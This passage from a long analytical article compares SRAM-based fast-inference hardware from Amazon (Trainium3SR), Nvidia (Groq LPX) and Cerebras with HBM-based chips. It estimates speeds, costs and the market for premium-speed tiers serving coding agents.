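Full production means that Nvidia is making the racks in volume, but customers may not be able to use them yet. In August, Harris expected the Nebius machines to go online later in 2026. Nvidia confirmed on 17 November that Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped, so the GPU half of the system is reaching customers. There seems to be no public report yet of a cloud service running on LPX.

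### A chip the size of a wafer

Chip makers normally print many identical chips on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across, and then cut them apart. Cerebras keeps most of the wafer in one piece. The largest square that fits on the wafer covers 45,000 square millimeters, more than 50 times the area of the largest ordinary chip, which is 858 square millimeters.

The current version, the WSE-3, has 44 GB of SRAM and, according to Cerebras, a memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second. It would take 88 Groq chips to match the capacity and 140 to match the bandwidth. Cerebras builds each WSE-3 into a machine called the CS-3.

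The main benefit of a wafer-scale processor is that data can travel between distant parts of it without leaving the silicon. Its cores are next to one another, and short wires in the silicon connect them. Groq's chips are in separate packages and need a schedule for the thousands of links between them.

Such a large chip will always have some defects. Makers of small chips can throw away the defective ones, but Cerebras would have to throw away nearly every wafer, so it builds in spare cores and routes data around faulty cores.

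### Models larger than one wafer

A single WSE-3 can hold a model with about 20 billion 16-bit weights. Cerebras splits the layers of a larger model across several machines, and each token passes from one machine to the next.

Splitting a model by layers doesn't speed up one user's answer, but each wafer is so fast that this matters little. The 4-bit version of Ergo would need 15 wafers. Each could read everything in its memory in 2.1 microseconds, so all 15 could do so one after another in about 31 microseconds. At 2,200 tokens per second, 455 microseconds are available for each token.

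It also needs far fewer messages between machines. A token would cross from one CS-3 to another 15 times, counting the return to the first machine. Even if each crossing took 10 microseconds, the total would be only 150 microseconds per token, compared with 324 microseconds for messages in the earlier estimate for large groups of Trainium3s. The cores also have to exchange results within each layer, but those messages stay on the wafer.

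Memory capacity remains a problem. The 15 wafers would have 34 GB left for KV caches, enough for six coding conversations of 142,000 tokens at the earlier estimate of 5.3 GB each. Each additional wafer would hold about eight more conversations. At 16 bits per weight, Ergo's weights alone would fill 51 wafers.

### Cerebras's customers and speeds

Cerebras says it runs models from OpenAI, Meta and Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, at up to 3,000 tokens per second. SiliconANGLE (2026) puts the CS-3's speed at several thousand tokens per second.

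OpenAI's "Ultrafast" mode runs on Cerebras hardware, and OpenAI promises a speed of 750 tokens per second, according to 凤凰网. That is much less than Cerebras's figure of 3,000. The two figures could both be right, because 3,000 is a maximum across several models, and the fastest was probably a small one. OpenAI also has good reason to promise less, since it has to deliver its speed to paying customers when the machines are busy.

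For someone using a large model, 750 is probably the more realistic figure. It is about a third of Amazon's peak for Ergo, but it comes from a commercial service, while Trainium3SR is still in limited preview.

Cerebras recently went public. AMD, which competes with Nvidia in GPUs, has announced it will combine its own racks with Cerebras chips. Nvidia, AMD and Amazon have now all decided to pair a conventional AI chip with an SRAM-based one.

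### Amazon's agreement with Cerebras

On 13 March 2026, nine months before Amazon announced its own SRAM chip, Amazon and Cerebras announced a joint service in which Trainium does the prefill and the CS-3 does the decode (Amazon, 2026). Trainium3SR divides the work the same way, but uses Amazon's SRAM chips instead of a Cerebras wafer.

Customers were to access the combined system only through Bedrock. *AWS Rises to the Agentic AI Moment With Cerebras Integration* (Burke, 2026) describes a multi-year agreement that puts CS-3 machines inside AWS data centers. According to Verdict, AWS also planned to offer open models and its own Nova models on Cerebras hardware later in 2026.

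The two halves of the system communicate over Elastic Fabric Adapter, AWS's network for linking servers. The KV cache has to cross this network. The earlier estimate puts that transfer at about 107 milliseconds for a 142,000-token conversation on a standard 400-gigabit connection. Trainium3SR's scale-up network could be much faster, which may be one of the advantages Amazon sees in designing all the parts itself.

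Cerebras expected this division of work to provide five times as much capacity for fast inference. The gain comes from moving prefill from the wafers to Trainium. If a wafer that does both jobs spends 80 percent of its time on prefill, the move leaves it five times as much time for decode. Prefill could plausibly take that large a share for coding agents, which send long prompts and often get short replies. The gain would be much smaller for a customer who sends short questions and gets long answers.

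For this reason, AWS and Cerebras planned to support both setups. IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* reports that the divided system suits large, steady workloads, while wafers that do both phases are still better for a varied mix of requests. Such a mix is likely to be a problem for Trainium3SR too.

Amazon promised to launch the joint service "in the next couple of months", which meant around the middle of 2026. It is unclear whether Trainium3SR will eventually replace the Cerebras machines or run alongside them.

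Both systems seem likely to run for some time, since the agreement covers several years and AWS can offer different models on each. AWS planned to put Nova and open models on Cerebras hardware, and it demonstrated Trainium3SR with Ergo. Customers already using a model on a CS-3 would have no reason to move until Amazon had adapted that model to its own chip.

In the longer run, Amazon has an incentive to prefer Trainium3SR to its joint system with Cerebras. Both use Trainium for prefill, and Amazon sells fast decode from both through Bedrock, but it doesn't have to share the revenue with Cerebras when it uses its own SRAM chip. It could still need Cerebras's capacity if demand grows faster than it can build SRAM chips.

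### The three systems compared

The table compares the systems as of early December 2026. For Nvidia, where the weights and KV cache are stored depends on which of the three arrangements an operator uses.

| | Amazon Trainium3SR | Nvidia Groq 3 LPX with Vera Rubin | Cerebras CS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights during decode | Probably all in SRAM | SRAM, or divided between SRAM and the GPUs' HBM | SRAM |
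| KV cache during decode | Probably SRAM | SRAM or the GPUs' HBM | SRAM |
| SRAM per decode chip | Undisclosed | 500 MB | 44 GB |
| Largest model with a published speed | Ergo, 1.1 trillion weights | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights (2 trillion in a projection) | Unclear; OpenAI's Ultrafast mode may use a larger model than the others |
| Best published speed | 2,200 tokens/s for Ergo, a peak (December 2026) | 3,431 tokens/s for Gemma 4 31B, a median; 4,767 on coding questions (August 2026) | Up to 3,000 tokens/s for models from OpenAI, Cognition and Meta (March 2026) |
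| Source of the speed | Amazon | Artificial Analysis; Nvidia for the coding questions | Cerebras |
| Access | Limited preview on AWS | Planned through Nebius, then Groq | OpenAI's Ultrafast mode; Bedrock under the March agreement |

### Why the fastest number doesn't win

The models are too different to rank the systems by their best speeds, which would put Nvidia first and Amazon last.

Gemma has no experts, so it uses all 31 billion of its weights for every token, while Ergo uses 55 billion. Multiplying these counts by the output speeds gives about 106 trillion weights applied per second for one user on LPX and about 121 trillion on Trainium3SR, which puts Amazon ahead by this measure.

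This isn't a fair ranking either, because neither system seems to spend most of its time reading weights. The number of layers may matter more, since a token has to go through them in order and the chips exchange messages in each one. Ergo also has 35 times as many weights as Gemma, so it probably needs far more chips, with longer distances between them.

The companies also report different kinds of speed. Nvidia's 3,431 is a median, so half the samples were faster. Amazon's 2,200 and Cerebras's "up to 3,000" are maximums, so Ergo's median must be below 2,200, perhaps far below. If each system guesses tokens ahead, its speed also depends on how predictable the test questions were.

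The token counts may also not be comparable. Models split text into tokens in different ways, so Artificial Analysis recounts every model's output with the same tokenizer, the program that does the splitting. Amazon hasn't said how it counts tokens. If Ergo uses 10 percent more tokens than that standard tokenizer for the same text, its 2,200 tokens per second would count as 2,000 in Artificial Analysis's test.

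How quickly a user gets a finished task also depends on how good the answers are. If Gemma needed two attempts at a programming problem that Ergo solved in one, and every answer were the same length, Ergo would finish writing sooner at 2,200 tokens per second than Gemma would at 3,431.

The obvious solution is to run the same model on all three systems, with the same prompts and a known number of users. This is possible with Gemma and Ergo, which both have open weights. Gemma would be easier to start with because, at 16 bits per weight, it fits in one LPX rack or two CS-3 machines. Ergo would be more useful because it would show how each system performs on a model that needs many racks or wafers.

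## Can chips that keep the model in high-bandwidth memory be fast enough?

Chips that keep the model in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can be fast enough in principle. By a rough calculation, one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips could generate Ergo's answers at 2,200 tokens per second for about three users at once. But the highest published speeds for large open models on HBM machines are around 400 tokens per second, and reserving a whole rack for three users is expensive.

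### The case against a separate SRAM chip

SRAM systems work best with models and conversations that fit in a small memory. *The Inference Unbundling*, by the venture capital firm Wing, notes that at reduced precision, a model with about 70 billion weights and its KV cache fit on one Cerebras wafer. Ergo has 16 times as many weights. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* argues that Cerebras's chips stop being worth their price once the model, or more likely the KV cache, outgrows the on-chip memory.

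Ergo's size supports this objection. The model's 4-bit version needs five Groq-based Nvidia racks, which would have room left for only two coding conversations of 142,000 tokens, at 5.3 GB each. A single Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM, so it could hold the same model and about 3,800 such conversations.

HBM machines are also easier to keep busy. An operator can run small batches for customers who pay for speed, then switch the same machine to large, cheap batches when demand for speed drops. The chips can also train models. Le Fil IA's *AWS présente Trainium4* (2026), an automated summary of an Amazon post, mentions reinforcement learning, where a model alternates between writing answers and learning from them. If one chip does both jobs, the operator can move capacity between them, which isn't possible with an SRAM chip built for decode.

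### Is there a speed ceiling?

The main objection to HBM chips is that they can't reach the highest speeds at any price. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras faster tokens please* argues that SRAM machines can reach speeds that are "simply impossible" on HBM chips, and can also serve more users at a premium speed.

The published speeds are consistent with this. These seem to be the highest figures from late 2026 for large open models on HBM machines:

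| Model | Machine | Output speed (tokens/s per user) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo, 1.1 trillion weights | Trainium3 | Over 400 | Amazon's figure; conditions undisclosed |
| A DeepSeek model | One Vera Rubin rack | 387 | AgentX coding sessions; about 90 percent of users get at least this speed |
| GLM-5.2/5.3, 744 billion weights | Trainium3 | About 350 | AgentX, 4-bit weights; about 90 percent of users get at least this speed |

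Trainium3SR's peak of 2,200 tokens per second for Ergo is more than five times as high. Amazon may have reached higher speeds with other models, since Le Fil IA reports over 2,500 tokens per second on several that it doesn't name. d-Matrix, a smaller firm, sells an SRAM-based accelerator called Corsair. *Inference Blindness*, by mtrajan, reports that Corsair takes 2 milliseconds per token on Llama-70B, or 500 tokens per second per user.

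However, the HBM figures probably come from machines that many users were sharing. By the same method as the earlier estimates, 64 Trainium3s serving 30 users with 8-bit weights and short conversations would give each user about 400 tokens per second. Amazon may therefore have traded speed for lower cost, setting its standard speed well below what the hardware could deliver to one person.

SRAM also uses less energy than HBM. BestHub's *Why SRAM Is Key to Overcoming GPU Limits in Inference* gives the energy to read one bit as 0.03 to 0.6 picojoules for SRAM and about 20 for HBM. At the HBM figure, reading Ergo's active 4-bit weights would take 4.4 joules per token, or nearly 10 kilowatts for one user at 2,200 tokens per second. That figure may be too high for recent memory, and a larger batch would spread the energy over more users.

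### Larger groups of linked chips

The first way to speed up inference from HBM is to have more chips read the model at once. Activant Capital, an investment firm, describes this as Nvidia's and Google's approach, while Cerebras and Groq rely on SRAM. Nvidia has since adopted SRAM as well.

Nvidia's GB300 and Vera Rubin racks each link 72 GPUs. A GB300 GPU reads its HBM at 8 TB/s and a Rubin GPU at 22 TB/s, so the racks' total bandwidths are 576 and 1,584 TB/s. The table shows estimates of how fast each rack could run Ergo with 4-bit weights if every user's conversation is 142,000 tokens long. The estimates use the earlier assumptions of 72 layers and 324 microseconds per token for messages, and leave out arithmetic, software overhead and speculative decoding. The cost is based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of $2.31 per hour for each GB300 chip, or $166 per hour for the rack, and covers decode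 only.

| Users at once | GB300 (tokens/s per user) | GB300 (cost per million tokens) | Vera Rubin (tokens/s per user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,630 | $17.60 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 2,200 | $7.00 | 2,690 |
| 8 | 1,600 | $3.60 | 2,310 |
| 32 | 810 | $1.80 | 1,530 |
| 128 | 410 | $0.90 | 910 |
| 512 | 170 | $0.50 | 420 |

Tokens from the same GB300 rack can sell for 50 cents or $7 per million, depending on how many people share the rack. Google described a similar trade-off in August at Hot Chips, a chip design conference. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the cost of inference rises quickly as latency falls.

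Vera Rubin's faster memory gives a single user only about 10 percent more speed, because messages take up most of the time. With 32 users, there is much more data to read, and the faster memory nearly doubles each user's speed. Vera Rubin's main advantage here is offering high speeds to more people at once.

### When would SRAM be cheaper?

An SRAM system has to be busy to pay for itself. The earlier best case had 72 users, each getting 2,200 tokens per second from Ergo with a conversation of 142,000 tokens. It needed about 1,870 chips with 0.5 GB of SRAM each. Nobody outside Amazon knows what its SRAM chip costs, so suppose each one costs $1.05 per hour, the same as a Trainium3:

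| Users on the SRAM system | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 72 (full) | $3.40 |
| 36 | $6.90 |
| 1 | $248 |

The GB300 rack costs $7 at the same speed, so on these assumptions the SRAM system is cheaper only if it stays at least half full. If the SRAM chips cost half as much, it would only need to stay a quarter full. The SRAM chips may well be cheaper than Trainium3s, since they don't need HBM.

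The result depends even more on how long the chips take to exchange data. The GB300 estimate uses 1.5 microseconds for each exchange. At 3 microseconds, these exchanges alone would limit the whole rack to about 1,540 tokens per second, too slow to reach 2,200 even for one user. But Davies and colleagues assume only 0.2 microseconds within small groups. With that delay, an operator could divide the rack into groups of 16 GPUs and serve about eight users at 2,140 tokens per second for roughly $2.70 per million tokens, which would beat even a full SRAM system.

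The two sides disagree less about memory than they seem to. If HBM chips could exchange small messages fast enough, they could compete at 2,200 tokens per second. The published speeds offer little evidence that they can compete at that speed yet, though few of the tests were designed to measure the maximum speed for a single user.

### More SRAM on an HBM chip

In April 2026, Google announced the TPU 8i, a tensor processing unit (TPU) designed mainly for inference. It combines the two kinds of memory on a smaller scale. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists 288 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 8.6 TB/s, and 384 MB of SRAM, three times as much SRAM as the previous generation had.

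Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says this SRAM is for "keeping a model's active working set entirely on-chip". That working set can't include all the weights of a model like Ergo, because the 4-bit version would need the SRAM of more than 1,400 TPUs and Google links at most 1,152.

Gupta and Mugazambi describe the more modest aim of holding more of the KV cache on the chip, so that the cores spend less time waiting during long conversations. Sixty-four TPUs together have 24.6 GB of SRAM, enough for four of the 5.3 GB caches. For one user, reading such a cache from HBM takes only about 10 of the estimated 384 microseconds per token, so keeping it in SRAM would help little. The saving could be larger with many users, but only short conversations would fit in SRAM.

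The TPU 8i's network may matter more for speed. Google's earlier TPUs use a torus, as Trainium2 machines do. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message may have to travel halfway around each ring, which takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The new network, Boardfly, puts four chips on a board, links eight boards into a group, and connects up to 36 groups with optical switches. A message takes at most seven hops.

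The chip also has a separate engine for combining partial results. Gupta and Mugazambi say it makes this step five times as fast within a chip. They also claim that Boardfly cuts latency by up to 50 percent for workloads with a lot of communication.

Halving the message time on 64 TPUs, from 324 to 162 microseconds per token, would raise the maximum speed for one Ergo user by 73 percent, from about 2,600 to 4,500 tokens per second. Doubling the HBM bandwidth instead would raise it by only 8 percent.

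These figures have yet to be demonstrated in practice. Google claims up to 80 percent better performance per dollar than its previous TPU, particularly for large mixture-of-experts models at low latency, but that isn't a measure of output speed. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced a larger version, TPU 8i Max, on 9 November. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists it with twice the compute, SRAM and HBM bandwidth of TPU 8i, but marks both inference chips "coming soon".

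### Storing numbers in fewer bits

The third way to speed up an HBM machine is to store numbers in fewer bits, so it has less data to read. But the coarser rounding can make the model less accurate. Trainium4 loses less precision by using computed-permutation trellis coding (CPTC), which also compresses its KV cache.

An ordinary 4-bit format rounds each number separately to one of 16 values, usually with a scaling factor that several numbers share. Trellis coding stores a group of numbers together as one string of bits. To read them back, the decoder slides a window along the string and turns the bits in each window into a number.

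For example, with one bit per number and a three-bit window, the string 01101 contains three windows: 011, 110 and 101. Each number can then have eight possible values instead of the two that a separate bit would allow. The first number takes three bits, and each later number adds only one.

Neighboring windows overlap, so the choice for one number limits the choices for the next. After 011, for example, the next window must start with 11, so it can only be 110 or 111. An encoder searches for the string that brings the whole group closest to the original numbers. A "trellis" is a diagram of the allowed steps from one window to the next.

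CPTC codes up to 256 numbers together, using 1 to 6 bits for each, according to Le Fil IA. "Computed" probably means the chip calculates each value from its bits instead of looking it up in a large table. Trainium4 has CPTC built into its hardware. Decoding billions of weights per token in software could cancel out the time saved by reading compressed weights from memory.

Diamant (2026), in *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI*, puts CPTC at 98 percent of the theoretical precision limit. Information theory sets a minimum average error for any method that uses a given number of bits. For numbers that follow a bell curve, the smallest possible mean squared error with b bits per number is:

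minimum error = variance × 2^(−2b)

With 4 bits, the minimum error is 1/256 of the variance, and each bit lost quadruples the error. Le Fil IA reports that existing 4-bit formats deliver only about three bits of effective precision. If the 98 percent figure is measured the same way, CPTC delivers about 3.92 of its 4 bits. Its error would then be about 12 percent above the minimum, while the error of a format with three effective bits would be four times the minimum. The 98 percent figure describes how accurately the chip stores numbers, so it doesn't mean a model keeps 98 percent of its accuracy on a benchmark.

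Customers could use this to get better quality at 4 bits, or go down to 3 bits with quality close to that of today's 4-bit formats. At 3 bits, Ergo's weights would shrink from 550 GB to about 413 GB.

CPTC made the KV cache 3.5 times smaller in Amazon's tests, so the same HBM could hold longer conversations or more users. It isn't clear what number format Amazon started from. The compressed cache uses about 4.6 bits per number if the original used 16, or about 2.3 if it used 8.

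### What Trainium4 would change

Amazon now expects Trainium4 to deliver ten times Trainium3's computing performance, up from the six times it promised in December 2025. Le Fil IA reports that AI agents helped achieve the increase by redesigning an important circuit in less than a week, making it 30 percent more energy-efficient. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) gives the launch target as the second half of 2027.

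| | Trainium3 | Trainium4 target | Implied figure for Trainium4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 144 GB | 2 times | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 4.9 TB/s | 5 times | 24.5 TB/s |
| Links to other chips | 2.56 TB/s | 2 times | 5.12 TB/s |
| Chips per system | Up to 144 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |

The new chip would have the same HBM capacity as Nvidia's Rubin and slightly more bandwidth. In 2025, Amazon planned for it to support NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for linking other companies' chips, so that Trainium and GPU servers could use the same type of rack.

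Trainium4's fivefold increase in bandwidth matters more for decode than its tenfold increase in compute. Under the assumptions used for the Nvidia racks, 64 Trainium4s would give a single Ergo user about 2,900 tokens per second, only 24 percent more than 64 Trainium3s. But with 32 users, each would get about 1,520 tokens per second, instead of 500 on the Trainium3s. If CPTC allowed 3-bit weights and made an 8-bit cache 3.5 times smaller, each of the 32 users would get about 1,910.

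That is close enough to 2,200 to raise doubts about the long-term need for a separate SRAM chip, if Trainium4 meets its targets and its links are fast enough. But Trainium4 is at least seven months away, and Trainium3SR is already in limited preview.

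## Who needs faster answers, and what does Amazon gain by selling them?

Faster output is worth most to someone who has to wait while a model writes a lot of text, such as a programmer using a coding agent. Trainium3SR might cut an average coding task from about 14 minutes to 6. Amazon hasn't announced a price for Turbo mode, but it would probably have to charge several times the standard rate to earn as much from its hardware.

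### Who is waiting?

People read about 5 or 6 tokens per second, so Ergo's standard speed is already far faster than anyone can read. More speed helps when the user needs the complete text before they can use it, or when another program processes the output.

Both are common with coding agents. The agent writes a command, runs it, looks at the result and decides what to do next. Each step depends on the one before, so extra machines can't run the steps at the same time. The only way to finish sooner is to make each step faster.

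Faster inference also helps users of reasoning models, who wait for the hidden reasoning to finish before seeing an answer. A customer could instead use the extra speed to get more reasoning in the same time. In ten seconds, Ergo can write 4,000 tokens of reasoning at its standard speed and 22,000 at Turbo mode's peak speed. The extra reasoning would help with some hard problems but not with easy ones.

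Voice assistants are a less obvious case. Speech at 150 words per minute requires only about 3 tokens per second, so almost any service can keep up once the assistant starts talking. Faster inference helps before then by letting the model reason more in the same pause. If the designer allows half a second, the model can write 200 tokens of reasoning at 400 tokens per second, or 1,100 at 2,200 tokens per second. Other delays, such as speech recognition and network transmission, stay the same.

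Amazon's examples of work for Ergo would benefit from faster answers to very different degrees. In one, the model wrote a complete chess game, with a computer opponent, from a 31-word prompt. Nearly all of that job is output, so it suits Turbo mode well. In another, Ergo sorted a weekend's customer support email. That job could run on Sunday night, and a company could speed it up by running many copies of the model on different messages. Amazon also suggests checking documents against a policy, where the model reads a great deal and may write only a few lines. Most of the computation is prefill, which Trainium3 does in either mode.

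Very short replies, such as a one-word label for an email, gain almost nothing.

Amazon's own chip designers have a moderate need for faster answers. Dolejš reports that the AI agents that redesigned a Trainium4 circuit ran hundreds of experiments at once, with automatic checks on each design. Faster decode would shorten the time an agent takes to propose a change, but not the checks, which run on ordinary processors and may take much longer.

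### A coding task in Turbo mode

On Amazon's private software test, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon calls this 50 percent faster, meaning Ergo could do one and a half tasks in the time Kimi takes for one. The time per task is 34 percent shorter.

Ergo also solved more of the tasks, 65.4 percent compared with Kimi's 58.6 percent. If failed attempts took as much time and money as successful ones, Ergo needed about 22 minutes and $2.16 per solved task, and Kimi about 37 minutes and $2.70.

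Amazon hasn't published the same test for Turbo mode, but a simple formula gives an estimate. If a share f of the time goes to generating tokens, and Turbo mode makes that part 5.5 times as fast, then:

new time = 14.3 × (1 − f + f ÷ 5.5) minutes

The rest of the time goes to prefill, running programs and waiting for tests, none of which Turbo mode speeds up. Amazon hasn't said what f is, so the shares in this table are assumptions:

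| Share of time spent generating tokens | Time per task in Turbo mode | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.8 minutes | 1.3 |
| 50% | 8.5 minutes | 1.7 |
| 70% | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 |
| 90% | 3.8 minutes | 3.8 |

At 70 percent, even an infinitely fast decoder would leave 4.3 minutes of other work. A small program with quick tests might be near the bottom of the table, while a large one that takes several minutes to compile would be near the top.

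Customers can check the 70 percent figure against their bills. If it is right, Ergo generates text for 10 minutes per task, or about 240,000 tokens at 400 per second. For the whole task to cost $1.41, output tokens could cost at most $5.90 per million, even if input were free. If Ergo's real output price is higher, the model must be writing fewer tokens, which means that either the true share is below 70 percent or the test ran at less than 400 tokens per second.

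The factor of 5.5 is also generous. With the speedup of 3.3 from the earlier example, the task would take 7.3 minutes at a 70 percent share.

### What is the time worth?

Suppose a programmer costs an employer $100 an hour. Turbo mode saves 8.2 minutes on the average task in the 70 percent case, which is worth $13.65 if the programmer would have spent all of it staring at the screen. Most programmers would do something else for part of that time. The next table shows how much the employer could pay per task before Turbo mode stopped being worthwhile:

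| Share of the saved time the programmer would have wasted | Value of the time saved | Highest worthwhile price per task | Multiple of the standard price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $13.65 | $15.06 | 10.7 |
| 50% | $6.83 | $8.24 | 5.8 |
| 10% | $1.37 | $2.78 | 2.0 |
| 0% | $0 | $1.41 | 1.0 |

An overnight job belongs in the last row. Nobody is waiting for it, so any surcharge is a waste of money.

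The earlier cost estimates suggest that Amazon would have to charge about three times its standard price to earn the same return on the imagined SRAM system when it is full, and about six times when it is half full. At $1.05 per chip-hour, 64 Trainium3s serving 32 Ergo users at about 500 tokens per second each would produce output for roughly $1.20 per million tokens. With conversations of the same length, the SRAM system would cost $3.40 per million when full and $6.90 when half full.

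If those multiples applied to the whole bill, Turbo mode at the lower price would pay off for programmers who would otherwise waste at least 21 percent of the time it saves. At the higher price, the threshold would be 52 percent. These estimates rely on a guess that an SRAM chip costs as much as a Trainium3. Amazon might also add the surcharge only to output tokens, which would raise the total bill by less.

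Running several agents at once is a cheaper way to save a programmer's time. Three independent tasks run in parallel at standard speed all finish in about 14.3 minutes, for $4.23. One Turbo agent doing them in turn would take 18.3 minutes and cost more. However, the programmer has to keep track of three jobs, and parallel agents don't help when the second task depends on the result of the first.

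So there is probably a market for Turbo mode at three times the standard price, but it is less clear that there is a large one at six times. Turbo mode will also compete with other fast services, including OpenAI's Ultrafast mode and the High Speed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Bedrock.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects speed to matter more when customers choose between models. Millward (2026) reports in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* that Jassy told investors six to eight models could each handle at least 95 percent of workloads within two to three years. The models would then differ in things like reasoning, coding, latency and cost. This supports the case for Trainium3SR, but customers with several adequate models to choose from may pick the cheapest.

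### Which models will run on it?

Ergo is the only model Amazon has demonstrated on Trainium3SR. The company plans to adapt other Bedrock models, including partners' models, but doesn't appear to have named any of them.

Anthropic and OpenAI would be the most important partners. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Amazon said that both had made "multi-year, multi-gigawatt commitments" to Trainium. A gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear reactor. But the commitments are for Trainium in general, and Amazon announced them four months before Trainium3SR, so they aren't evidence that either company will run its models on the SRAM chip.

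Faster inference would help users of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which can spend more than six minutes reasoning at its highest setting. But Anthropic writes its own low-level programs for Trainium, and it would probably need new ones for a chip with a different kind of memory. Cerebras already supplies OpenAI with fast decode.

Amazon has experience moving Bedrock to its own hardware. In its report on the last quarter of 2025, it said that most Bedrock inference was already running on Trainium2.

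The usual objection to Trainium has long been its software. In December 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that AWS was publishing the code of its Trainium software in stages, hoping outside developers would improve it. The firm argued that Nvidia's software owes its strong position to the millions of outside developers who have contributed to it. At the time, most researchers wanted a feature that groups a Trainium chip's eight cores so that a program can treat them as one, but AWS didn't expect to support it until mid-2026.

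Chen and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that software used to be a "humongous challenge" for Trainium but no longer is. That is a stronger claim than Chen and Patel made after using Neuron for a few weeks, and it is about Trainium3, not Trainium3SR.

Amazon has to do nearly all the work for the SRAM chip. Customers reach Turbo mode through Bedrock, where Amazon runs the model, so outside developers have little chance to find bugs or write faster code. Customers risk less than a partner that adapts its model. If Turbo mode disappoints, they can switch to standard mode or take Ergo's open weights to another host, and they lose only the extra speed.

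### Is there enough hardware?

Amazon hasn't said how much capacity it will add to the limited preview, and it is already struggling to meet demand for ordinary AI chips. Jassy said that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

One chip every 14 seconds is about 2.3 million a year. At that rate, the imagined SRAM system of 1,870 chips would take a little over seven hours to install, and it could generate text for 72 users at once. In the six-minute example, an agent generates text about 30 percent of the time, so the system could in theory serve about 240 agents. A hundred such systems could serve 24,000 agents and would take a month to install.

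The SRAM chips would probably add to Amazon's chip supply without displacing its other chips, since they don't use up scarce HBM. But they still need space and power in data centers, and every system needs Trainium3s for prefill. Amazon could rent those Trainium3s to someone else almost immediately, so Turbo mode has to earn more than ordinary inference to be worth offering.

Amazon's money is also tighter than it was a year ago. The company expects to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, and significantly more in 2027. Most of the 2026 spending is for AWS, though the total also covers robots and satellites. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was negative $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, compared with positive $14.8 billion a year earlier.

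Jassy defends the spending by calling AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, and says Amazon must invest to keep its lead and can afford to. AWS has an order backlog of $578 billion, and Jassy expects its revenue to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

### More revenue from each token

Bedrock's growth gives Amazon a reason to want a premium product. 鲍 reports that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier, while the tokens Bedrock processed grew nearly 17-fold. If all customers' spending grew at the same rate as those large companies' spending, Amazon's revenue per token fell by more than half. That may be because customers moved to cheaper models, or because agents send many cached input tokens. A fast tier would let Amazon charge more for some tokens without raising prices for everyone.

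Because Amazon designs the chip, it also avoids paying another chip company's profit margin. It can pass part of that saving on to customers and keep the rest. Xie and colleagues say that competing chip sellers charge "huge markups". Amazon says customers who used its own chips, Trainium and Graviton, saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### The chip business

Annapurna, the Amazon group that designs its chips, used to belong to AWS. Xie and colleagues report that a reorganization in December 2025 moved it to a separate organization under Peter DeSantis, who reports to Jassy rather than to Matt Garman, the head of AWS. They say the group now has its own profit and loss account. One executive therefore oversees both Ergo and the chip it runs on, which must make it easier to design them together.

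Amazon's own results support the claim that chips have become a big business. For the last quarter of 2025, the company reported a combined annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of over $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton. By the second quarter of 2026, the rate for the whole chips business was over $25 billion. Dolejš includes Nitro, the networking and security hardware, in the second figure, so part of the increase may come from counting more products.

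In the same results, Amazon reported a run rate of over $25 billion for AWS's AI business. The two figures presumably overlap, because Trainium is both a chip and an AI product, so adding them would count some revenue twice.

Amazon (2026) puts AWS's total run rate at $184 billion for the third quarter, which implies about $169 billion for the second. Chips account for roughly 15 percent of AWS's run rate, if Amazon counts chip revenue within AWS. None of that chip revenue came from Trainium3SR, which didn't reach its first customers until December.

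### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Amazon's chip revenue has so far come mainly from renting chips out through AWS. *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) reports that on the second-quarter call, Jassy first raised the possibility of selling Trainium to other companies' data centers, calling it a "real chance". On the third-quarter call, he said of making Trainium available outside AWS, "We intend to do so late in 2027."

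Xie and colleagues write that Jassy was talking about Trainium3, but in the published quotation he says only "Trainium". The difference matters because Amazon expects to launch Trainium4 in the second half of 2027. A buyer late that year might prefer the new chip, although Amazon could keep its first Trainium4s for AWS and sell the older chip.

It is also unclear what Amazon will sell. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) describes the plan as chip sales. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Amazon would start with complete, ready-to-use systems. Amazon hasn't confirmed this or announced prices, customers or specifications, though it has already tested Trainium in other companies' data centers.

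Some customers can get Trainium on their own premises sooner. EconoTimes reports that AWS, through its AI Factories service, installs and manages AI hardware in a customer's building, and the customer provides the space and electricity.

Amazon hasn't said whether it will sell Trainium3SR to other companies. A complete system would compete with Nvidia's LPX racks, and buyers who need fast answers from private data might pay well for it. But the buyer would have to keep the SRAM chips busy. That would be harder for a single company, whose programmers mostly work the same hours, than for Bedrock, which can fill the chips with requests from thousands of companies in different time zones.
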